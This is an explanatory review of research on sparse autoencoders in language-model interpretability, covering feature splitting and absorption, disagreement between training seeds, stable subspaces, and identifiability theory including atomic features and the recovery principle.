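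Splitting is evidence against uniqueness, and it also makes it harder to say when two latents are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyse an idealised split in which each part keeps the original latent's decoder direction but activates on a separate subset of its inputs. The decoder similarity between the original and each part is then 1, while their activation similarity is $\sqrt{m_i/m}$, where $m_i/m$ is part $i$'s share of the original latent's total squared activation. With three equal parts, the activation similarity is 0.58, which would miss a 0.7 threshold even though the decoder directions are identical.

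Feature absorption is a more serious problem. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give an example from earlier work in which an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should activate on "lion", but the general one can fail to do so.

This comes from the same pressure towards sparsity that produces the "blue square" latent. If the "lion" latent points midway between the network's directions for "lion" and "starts with L", it can supply both by itself, and the SAE reconstructs the activation just as well as long as the general "starts with L" latent is off for that word.

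The result is a general latent with exceptions that its label doesn't mention. Someone who looked at its strongest activations would see many words starting with L and label it "starts with L". If they then used it to find every such word, they would miss "lion", even though the network represents that word's first letter in the usual way. This is worse than an obviously missing latent for someone trying to show that a feature plays no part in some computation.

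### Breaking latents into parts

Leask and colleagues also noticed that some latents in larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as one would expect if the larger SAE had combined them. To look for such combinations systematically, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE rebuilds the first SAE's latents from meta-latents.

Each latent in the SAE with 49,152 latents activated about four of 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

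Leask and colleagues tested whether such decompositions are informative by showing a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with that of the nearest latent in that SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE's reconstruction only slightly worse.

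The meta-SAE result is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs are not atomic dictionary elements, since combinations of a smaller set of directions can approximate them. But the approximation is rough, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the unexplained part of the Einstein latent may be specific to Einstein rather than a combination of other features.

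The meta-latents haven't been shown to be atomic either. They come from the same kind of sparse training, with a dictionary size the researchers chose, and a third SAE might well break them down further. We also can't tell from the geometry whether the network uses the parts separately. A network could use "Einstein" as a single unit and still give it a direction that overlaps with "scientist", because similar text tends to follow both.

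### Changing only the random seed

One might expect larger SAEs to differ from smaller ones because they have room for more features. A difference between two SAEs with the same size, training objective and training data is harder to explain away. Paulo and Belrose trained Top-k SAEs that matched in all these respects and saw the data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

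Latents have no inherent order, so Paulo and Belrose first matched them using an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

On a layer of Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared 42% of them. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Most pairs of latents were either clearly similar or clearly unrelated, so near matches do not explain the low overlap.

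Training more SAEs reduces the share of latents found in only one of them, but many remain. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many SAEs one trained.

Many of the unmatched latents are also easy to interpret. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could tell with 87% accuracy which texts activated the latent. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A researcher with only the first SAE would have had good reason to think this was one of the network's features, but would not have found it with only the second.

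Larger dictionaries and more active latents both reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an extreme case of the effect of more active latents. With 64 or 128 active latents, agreement between seeds rose during training, but with 256 it stayed near zero. The same study found that six statistics from a single SAE can help predict which of its latents will reappear. Given one latent that reappears and one that doesn't, a classifier based on these statistics scores the reappearing one higher about 87% of the time.

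Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. If that is the whole explanation, there might still be a single best dictionary that training fails to find. Longer training alone does not seem to find it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) increased the training data for GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The share of latents that almost never reappeared fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. Better optimisation might do more, but only if the activation vectors determine a single sparse dictionary. Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features addresses whether they do.

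### Which latents reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none, so they call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

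Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling. Among latents with reasonably accurate automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. Removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more harm.

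They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the resulting latents were stable, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. This partly addresses the concern that agreement is only an artefact of the method, because if SAE training produced the same latents regardless of the network, it should have done so here too. The stable latents found in the trained GPT-2 therefore reflect something it learned, though they need not be the units in which it computes.

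The claim that unstable latents are unimportant needs qualifying. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the 50 most important latents in each SAE. For Top-k SAEs and two related designs, in networks where a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance in activations, the share of these latents that recurred across seeds was 7 to 53 percentage points lower than the share for latents in general. Both findings can hold, since an SAE could have thousands of unstable latents that hardly matter and a few dozen that matter a great deal, but the most important latents aren't necessarily the reproducible ones.

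### Stable subspaces without stable latents

When a latent from one SAE fails to reappear in another, the second SAE may have ignored that region of activation space, or it may have covered the region with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The main dimensions occupied by one SAE's unstable latents captured another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the other SAE's own main dimensions did.

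A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from some collection of directions. Two SAEs can agree completely on a subspace and share none of the latents in it. Suppose the first SAE has latents along

$$(1,0,0), \quad (0,1,0), \quad (0,0,1)$$

and the second has latents along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2).$$

Both sets consist of three perpendicular directions and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 2/3, so none would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. If the latents in the first set stood for French, legal text and negation, each latent in the second set would be a mixture of all three.

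If two SAEs agree on latents, they also agree on the subspaces those latents span, but different latents can span the same subspace. Subspaces should therefore depend less on the random seed than latents do. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) illustrates this with a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity. Every optimal solution for a given set of data recovers the same subspace, and the training procedure determines the axes inside it. An SAE has much less freedom, since reordering and rescaling its latents are generally the only changes that have no effect. However, latents that are often active together may still have some approximate freedom to rotate within their group.

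Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could produce unstable latents by building artificial data from known features. They placed 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 in generic directions and the other 20 confined to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly every time, while latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The subspaces that the SAEs learned for those 20 features were still more similar than expected by chance.

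The experiment shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to make latents unstable. The low match rate suggests that many of the learned latents pointed partly out of the plane and picked up other features. The SAEs probably weren't rotating evenly spaced latents within the plane. If they had been, every direction in the plane would have been within 45 degrees of one of an SAE's four latents, and nearly all the latents would have had a match at 0.7.

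The subspaces in GPT-2 are also much larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, which counts the dimensions a set of directions occupies and gives weak dimensions less weight. In sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and stable latents about 620. Subspaces of that size overlap considerably by chance, because a random $r$-dimensional subspace captures on average $r/768$ of the variance of any set of directions. The close match between seeds still needs explaining, but part of the explanation may be that GPT-2's activations vary more in some directions than in others, which would be a property of the activations as a whole rather than of particular features. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises from crowding. A concept that occupies several dimensions without preferred axes would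 produce similar results.

Even so, a stable subspace is useful. Researchers can measure how much of an activation vector falls inside it, remove that part and see what changes, and repeat the measurement with an SAE trained from another seed. If nothing in the subspace affects a computation, they can rule out every feature stored only there without identifying any of them. But if removing the subspace changes the model's behaviour, they can't tell from the subspace alone which feature is responsible or how to alter one feature without disturbing its neighbours. The subspace also doesn't provide the list of separate, labelled items that the strong feature hypothesis predicts.

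### Studies that report higher agreement

Several studies report much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose did, but some of them started their runs from identical dictionaries. Archetypal SAEs, which are meant to make dictionaries more reliable, build each decoder direction as a weighted average of fixed points, usually the centres of clusters in the data. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that the published comparisons gave every run the same cluster centres and the same initial weights on them. Because the dictionaries were identical before training, their similarity afterwards was not evidence that training had brought them together.

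When Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs from different random weights, the average distance between a latent and its nearest counterpart (1 minus the cosine similarity) was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary Top-k SAEs. They also found that activation vectors often share a large average component, which makes unrelated directions look alike. In Pythia 160M, subtracting this average reduced the mean similarity between cluster centres from 0.36 to almost zero.

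Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) also compared SAEs that shared a starting point. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, they adapted existing SAEs to a model that handles images as well as text, then repeated the adaptation with a new seed and data order. 84% of latents had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the latent with the same number in the other run. Because both runs began from the same trained SAE, this figure measures how little the latents moved. A latent's best match had the same number more than 99.5% of the time, which would happen only by chance if the starting points were unrelated. Paulo and Belrose learned that Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, used one random seed throughout, which may also inflate the measured agreement between its SAEs.

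| Study | SAEs compared | Start | Rule for a match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Top-k, Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Different seeds | Same partner, encoder and decoder at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Top-k, GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Different seeds | Nearest decoder direction at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | ReLU, GPT-2, equal sizes | Different seeds | Nearest decoder direction above 0.7 | 94% |
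| Varadi and colleagues | ReLU, molecular model (layer 1), 4,096 and 8,192 latents | Different sizes | Nearest decoder direction above 0.9 | 82% |
| Batra and colleagues | JumpReLU, PaliGemma 2, 16,384 latents | Same trained SAE | Same-numbered decoder direction at least 0.9 | 84% |

The two Top-k results differ mainly in dictionary size, model and whether the encoders must also match. One-to-one pairing makes little difference, since Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches with it.

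Varadi and colleagues asked how many latents in a small SAE have a counterpart in a larger one. This is an easier test, because the larger SAE can contain any number of latents that the smaller one lacks. Their figures also fell with depth. In the last layer, the average similarity was 0.86, but only 53% of latents passed the 0.9 threshold. Average similarity therefore tends to make agreement look better than the share of latents that pass a threshold.

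Decoder similarity can also be misleading. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that in SAEs with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have identical decoder directions but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but identical activations. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends the more direct check of removing each latent in a matched pair and comparing the effects on the network's output.

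The type of SAE is the most likely reason for the 94% that Leask and colleagues found, which wasn't due to a shared start or an especially lenient threshold. They used ReLU SAEs with the original penalty on the sizes of the activations, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with this type. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs at about 60 active latents, 81% of a ReLU SAE's latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for Top-k. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, at 83% rather than 89%. Brzozowski and Chung say that *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritize consistency, instead found Top-k SAEs more consistent in its chosen settings. Differences in how many latents never activate may explain part of the conflict.

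Changes to the training objective can raise agreement without making reconstruction worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a gated GPT-2 SAE, whose usual penalty leaves some of the weights that set activation sizes unconstrained. When the penalty was applied directly to those sizes, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared rose from 11% to 98%. Reconstruction error fell slightly, although a few more latents were active at a time. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) instead force each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of 1. This also makes separately trained dictionaries more similar and improves reconstruction.

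SAEs trained with different seeds disagree partly because of flaws in particular SAE designs, and better designs may remove much of the disagreement. A given training method would then produce nearly the same features each time, as principal component analysis does, but this wouldn't show that the method is the right one. The features could still depend on choices such as dictionary size. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, 94% of latents had a counterpart in another run of the same size, but when the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 43% of the latents in the larger SAE had no counterpart in the smaller one.

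## When sparse features are uniquely determined

A dictionary is identifiable when the activation vectors determine it, so that no other dictionary fits them apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Good reconstruction can't guarantee this. If a dictionary $A$ with feature strengths $z(x)$ reproduces every activation vector, one can insert any invertible matrix $Q$ and its inverse, as between two layers with no nonlinearity:

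$$f(x) = Az(x) = (AQ)(Q^{-1}z(x)),$$

so the dictionary $AQ$ reproduces the vectors just as well with the strengths $Q^{-1}z(x)$. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because when $z(x)$ has few nonzero entries, $Q^{-1}z(x)$ usually has many. But as Shi and colleagues point out, finding the strengths when the dictionary is known and finding the dictionary itself are separate problems, and sparsity can fail to settle either.

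### One dictionary, several descriptions

Suppose a dictionary includes the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.5,1)$. The vector $(2,1)$ then has two descriptions:

$$2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.5\,(1,0) + 1\,(-0.5,1).$$

Both descriptions are exact and use two latents. If the latents for $(0,1)$ and $(-0.5,1)$ have different labels, the same activation vector gets two different interpretations. With directions scaled to length one, the usual penalty on activation sizes would favour the first description (a total of 3 against about 3.62), but a smaller total is not evidence that the network uses those features.

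Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this ambiguity can affect a whole SAE. For some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder that uses all the latents can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally accurately but activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. Two SAEs could therefore have identical decoder directions and still activate different latents on the same texts.

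The ambiguity in the example arises because the three directions can cancel: $(0,1) - 0.5\,(1,0) - (-0.5,1) = 0$. More generally, if two descriptions with at most $k$ active latents give the same vector, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ directions that sums to zero. If no set of $2k$ or fewer directions can cancel, the two descriptions must be the same. The smallest number of directions that can cancel is called the spark of the dictionary, so sparse descriptions are unique when

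$$\operatorname{spark}(A) > 2k.$$

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the standard form of this result: if a description of a vector has fewer than $\operatorname{spark}(A)/2$ active entries, every other description of the same vector has more. In the example the spark is 3, so the guarantee covers only vectors that a single latent can describe.

High-dimensional spaces can hold large dictionaries with unique sparse descriptions. With suitable directions, such as random ones, the number of dimensions needed to recover $K$ active features out of $N$ grows like $K\log(N/K)$. For ten active features out of a million, that is about 115 dimensions, ignoring a constant factor. But learned directions aren't random, and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers can't simply check a large dictionary for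 uniqueness.

Since real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, small groups of directions also have to stay clearly distinguishable. The directions $(0,1)$ and $(0.01,1)$ don't cancel, but a tiny error is enough to confuse them. Theorists therefore use a stronger condition, a version of the restricted isometry property:

$$\lVert Av \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

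Here $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number. A larger $\gamma$ means that an error in the activation vector has less effect on the recovered strengths.

### What the data must contain

When the dictionary is unknown, it has to be inferred from the data. Suppose exactly two features are active on every input. The vector for a text about tennis and England lies in the plane containing those two feature directions. If there are many such texts and the feature strengths vary, the vectors spread out over the plane, so the plane can be identified. Another plane can be identified from texts about tennis and France. The two planes meet along a line, which must be the tennis direction. If every set of four directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, planes with no feature in common meet only at the origin, so every line where two planes meet is a feature direction.

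This reasoning fails if tennis and England always occur together, because there is then only one plane, and other pairs of directions within it may fit equally well. It also fails if the two strengths always have the same ratio. The vectors then lie along a line, so a single compound direction describes them with one latent instead of two.

The nine compounds beat the six real features in the coloured-shapes example because the strengths of colour and shape had a fixed ratio. If these strengths varied independently, the "blue square" direction could not reproduce a vector with twice as much blue as square, and the nine-compound dictionary could no longer represent every vector exactly with one latent at a time.

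*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves a general theorem of this kind from the spark condition. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data and to cases where only some combinations of features occur, as long as the overlaps between those combinations isolate each feature. The proofs assume enormous amounts of data. With 1,000 features and ten active at a time, the later theorem uses more than $10^{24}$ vectors for each combination. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem can't guarantee that a dictionary learned from a real corpus is unique.

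### A theory of atomic features

These theorems compare dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, but nobody knows how many features a network has or how many are active at once. Peng and colleagues therefore ask whether a dictionary can be unique when both numbers may vary.

Peng and colleagues make the linear representation hypothesis precise by postulating that $f(x) = Az(x)$ holds exactly for every possible input, where the dictionary $A$ contains $M$ directions, called atoms, and $z(x)$ gives their strengths. The strengths are nonnegative, and at most $K$ of them are nonzero. The atoms have length one and satisfy the condition above with $k = K$.

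Their uniqueness theorem also requires $z$ to be rich. For every group of $K$ atoms there must be inputs that activate no others, and the strengths on those inputs must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Now take a rival dictionary $B$ with $m$ directions and strengths $u(x)$, at most $k$ of them active, which satisfies the same kind of condition and is also exact, so that $f(x) = Bu(x)$ for every input. Suppose that any one of the following holds:

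- $m = M$ and $k = K$
- $k < K$
- $m < M$ and $k < 2K$

Then $B$ and $u$ are the same as $A$ and $z$, apart from the order of the atoms. Therefore, no exact dictionary can use fewer active features than the atomic one, and any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many on some input.

The proof for smaller dictionaries connects each atom to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. If the rival never uses $2K$ directions at once, one can give every atom a rival direction of its own, so the rival can't be smaller after all. Peng and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They also show that for almost every choice of atomic directions, a smaller exact dictionary with $M'$ directions, more than the $d$ dimensions of the space, needs

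$$K' \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-M'}{M}$$

active features on some inputs. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, leaving out a tenth of the atoms would raise this number to more than 300.

If the postulate and the richness condition hold, a network has a complete dictionary that is unique among efficient ones. The dictionary is also atomic in the sense that no atom is a combination of fewer than $2K$ others. The theorem doesn't show that people can understand the atoms or that other networks share them.

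Richness is hard to satisfy. With 1,000 atoms and ten active at a time, the possible inputs must cover all of the roughly $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups of ten. Some features also exclude or imply each other, as "cat" implies "animal", so some groups cannot occur. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which no SAE achieves.

### Which atoms a small dictionary should find

Peng and colleagues' second main result, which they call the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. A dictionary that contained only the $m$ most common atoms would miss, on average,

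$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M$$

active atoms per input. The theorem is that a dictionary of size $m$ with close to the lowest possible error contains a close match for every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Keeping the $m$ most common atoms is always an option, so the best dictionary's error is at most proportional to $T(m)$. Failing to represent atom $i$ costs an amount proportional to $p_i$. When $p_i$ is much larger than $T(m)$, a good dictionary can't afford that cost.

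An SAE might still save space by combining two atoms that often occur together. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until they need to describe a tree somewhere else. The theorem therefore requires any two atoms to sometimes occur apart. It also requires the strengths to vary and the SAE's limit on active latents to equal $K$.

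The guarantee covers only a small part of the dictionary. If the frequency of the $i$-th atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms it covers grows only as the square root of the dictionary size $m$. SAEs did much better than this in simulations where each input activated eight of 4,096 known atoms in 512 dimensions. With moderately skewed frequencies and the right sparsity, 94 to 96% of an SAE's latents had a match in every larger SAE, where a match means that the two latents' activations correlated at 0.8 or more.

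### Parents and children

The requirement that atoms sometimes occur apart fails when one feature implies another. Suppose a network represents "pet" along $(1,0)$ and "cat" along $(0,1)$, and "pet" is active whenever "cat" is. A text about a cat has strengths 2 and 1, so its vector is $(2,1)$. A rival dictionary with $(-0.5,1)$ in place of $(0,1)$ gives the same vector with strengths 2.5 and 1. In general, for a parent $i$, a child $j$ and any $\lambda \ge 0$,

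$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

The directions are therefore not unique, although the "pet" and "cat" latents are each active on exactly the same texts in both dictionaries. If "cat" could occur without "pet", its vector $(0,1)$ would need only one latent in the original dictionary but two in the rival, $0.5\,(1,0) + 1\,(-0.5,1)$, so the original would be sparser.

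A researcher who only wants to detect cats can use either dictionary. The choice matters for steering, because adding $(0,1)$ to an activation vector strengthens only "cat", while adding $(-0.5,1)$ also weakens "pet".

A negative $\lambda$ can produce absorption. If parent and child always have equal strength when the child is active, setting $\lambda = -1$ turns the parent latent off on all those inputs, so one fewer latent is active. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the strengths vary fully. The child is then sometimes stronger than the parent, and the rival would need a negative activation on those inputs. Under that assumption, they prove a version of the recovery principle for families of one parent and two children. A large enough SAE should have a latent that activates with the parent and a separate latent for each child.

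This implies that, in feature splitting, a parent feature that disappears as SAEs grow should come back when they grow further. Suppose the parent is "pet" and its children are "cat" and "dog". If the SAE has only one latent for all three, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of each child, and the latent is active for the whole family. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent is active for every pet. With three, the SAE can learn the parent and both children separately.

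### Three tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained Top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors and matched latents one to one at a decoder similarity of 0.7.

The first test was whether latents in small SAEs persist in larger ones. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match in every larger SAE. When latents were matched by correlated activations instead of similar directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

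In the second test, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of the data, one of which left out every dataset built from Wikipedia. Between any two mixtures, 26% to 59% of the SAE directions matched, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal components. Principal components are a weak baseline, because a small change in the data can rotate those with similar variance. Some mixtures also overlap, since one contains all the datasets in the other four.

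The third test used hierarchies with known labels: words that begin with one or two given letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological group. For each label, they chose the latent that best identified it and scored that latent on held-out examples. At every level of every hierarchy, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. A larger SAE offers more candidate latents, which may account for some of the gain, especially for narrow categories. This is less likely to explain the gain for broad categories, because if latents only became narrower as the SAE grew, none would cover a whole continent or class of animals.

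Some parent latents disappeared and then returned as the SAEs grew. In an SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of held-out words beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% with 2,048 latents and was back to 95% with 131,072. The dip vanished when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so allowing too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting.

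They also repeated the training of three Gemini SAEs with a new random seed.

| Latents | Match with another seed | Match in every larger SAE | Match in every larger SAE, with 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At least 32% of the latents in the smallest SAE reappeared with another seed but were missing from at least one larger SAE. Reproducible latents can therefore still depend on dictionary size, as in Leask and colleagues' SAEs.

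### How far the tests support the postulate

These results count against the view that larger SAEs simply keep splitting features into finer ones. They are compatible with the instability that Paulo and Belrose found, because agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries grew in both studies, and the recovery principle covers only the most common atoms. More common latents were more likely to persist. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92% of the time.

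But many other theories also predict that common latents will be more stable. An SAE trains on more examples of a common pattern, so it can estimate the pattern's direction more accurately whether or not the network builds its vectors from atoms. The theorem also doesn't predict a figure such as 70%, because the constant $C$ is unknown, so almost any sizeable overlap would have passed the first two tests. The return of lost parents is a more distinctive prediction, and I think it is the best evidence for the theory so far, though it seems to depend on how the analyst sets the sparsity.

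Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that atoms exist, and that its strong conclusion could count against the linear representation hypothesis. They have not yet tested the theory on residual streams, where most of the evidence of instability comes from. An embedding model has to summarise a whole text in one vector, and a short list of topics may describe that summary better than it describes a model's intermediate state partway through a sentence.

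It is also unclear which latents are the atoms. Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins and rebuild smaller SAEs' latents from them. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responds to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers films. They approximate its direction with 17 latents from the largest SAE, including separate ones for the films and the electrical devices. Leask and colleagues do the reverse, breaking the latents of a large SAE into a smaller set. Since both decompositions are possible, decomposing a latent into others doesn't show which of them are basic to the network.

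The theory could reconcile the two results. An SAE limited to fewer active latents than the true $K$ has to learn compounds, however many latents it has in total. Peng and colleagues predict that Anthropic's large SAEs have this problem, since many of their latents for related things point in similar directions. In Peng and colleagues' own SAEs, the median similarity between the latents for prefixes beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072, although the number of active latents also doubled. But nobody knows $K$, and if analysts can blame every unstable or compound latent on the wrong sparsity setting, the theory becomes very hard to refute. An independent estimate of $K$ would make it much easier to test.

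### Why a network might store features linearly

Peng and colleagues assume that activation vectors are sparse sums. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) try to explain why they would be in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They suppose that the world contains underlying variables $z$, such as whether a scene includes an elephant, and that a complicated function $g$ turns these variables into an image. The network then computes an activation vector $f(g(z))$ from the image.

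Klindt and colleagues base their theoretical case mainly on a theorem about classifiers by Reizinger and colleagues. If the data meet certain assumptions about how examples cluster, and training reaches the lowest possible error, then the combined map from $z$ to the activation vector is linear. The network has therefore recovered the variables up to a linear transformation, which could still mix them. Sparse coding would then undo the mixing, because only a few variables are active at once. Since the true variables are unknown, Klindt and colleagues propose checking the result by measuring how interpretable the recovered features are.

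If this worked, the structure of the world would determine the features, and the analyst would only have to recover them. But the two steps don't yet fit together. The theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, but sparse coding is needed because there are more variables than dimensions. Sparse coding also needs sparse variables, and the theorem is about dense ones on a sphere. The final check assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them, which is one of the claims in question. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge the mismatches, and also that assuming the data come from a set of true variables is controversial.

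### Redesigning the autoencoder

Even if the data determine one dictionary, a different one may score better on an SAE's training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a recent analysis showing that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive dot product. The paper itself does not assume that sparse features generated the data, and studies what optimal dictionaries must look like in general.

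Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations. Researchers can measure this agreement without knowing the true features. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs will agree if both reconstruct well, the latents that occur together are distinct enough, and the data contain varied enough combinations of latents. The distinctness condition covers only combinations that occur in the data, so it is much easier to check than the spark.

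They then change the Top-k design in three ways. Activations may be negative, so the SAE doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions. An extra penalty discourages overlap between latents that are likely to be active together. A five-step encoder replaces the usual single-step one, which is often too simple to find the best sparse description even when the dictionary is right.

After the latents of two SAEs are matched, their agreement is the number active in both divided by the number active in either. The artificial data have 4,096 known random directions in 768 dimensions. The real data are activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2.

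| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The full redesign almost solves the artificial problem, but on real activations its training runs agree with each other less than those of the ordinary Top-k SAE. It still has the lowest reconstruction error of the four. Nelson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the training process, which may fail to find the best solution. Another possibility is that the real activations, unlike the artificial data, weren't generated from a sparse dictionary. A more powerful encoder would then have more ways to fit whatever a sparse dictionary leaves out. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

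### Using more than one layer

The SAE objective uses only the activations of one layer at a time, not what the network does with them next. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) argues that this omission is why SAEs are not identifiable. The paper treats the layers as steps in time and studies how the residual stream changes from one step to the next.

A layer changes the activation vector $x$ in a nonlinear way. Dhor and Chen instead follow a list of functions of the vector, $\Psi(x)$, which might include its coordinates and their products. If the list is well chosen, a matrix can describe how these functions change:

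$$\Psi(x_{\text{next}}) = A\,\Psi(x) + Bu.$$

Here $A$ is no longer a dictionary but the matrix that carries the functions forward by one layer, and $u$ is the information that attention brings in from other words. This is a version of the Koopman operator, a standard tool for nonlinear systems. Changing the basis changes the entries of $A$ but not its eigenvalues, the factors by which certain combinations of the functions grow or shrink at each step. For example,

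$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

describe the same process in axes 45 degrees apart, and both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5.

Dhor and Chen prove that one can estimate the eigenvalues from $M$ samples with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$, so four times as much data halves the error. The estimates converged on all three language models they tested, and on Qwen3-8B-Base the error fell at almost exactly the predicted rate.

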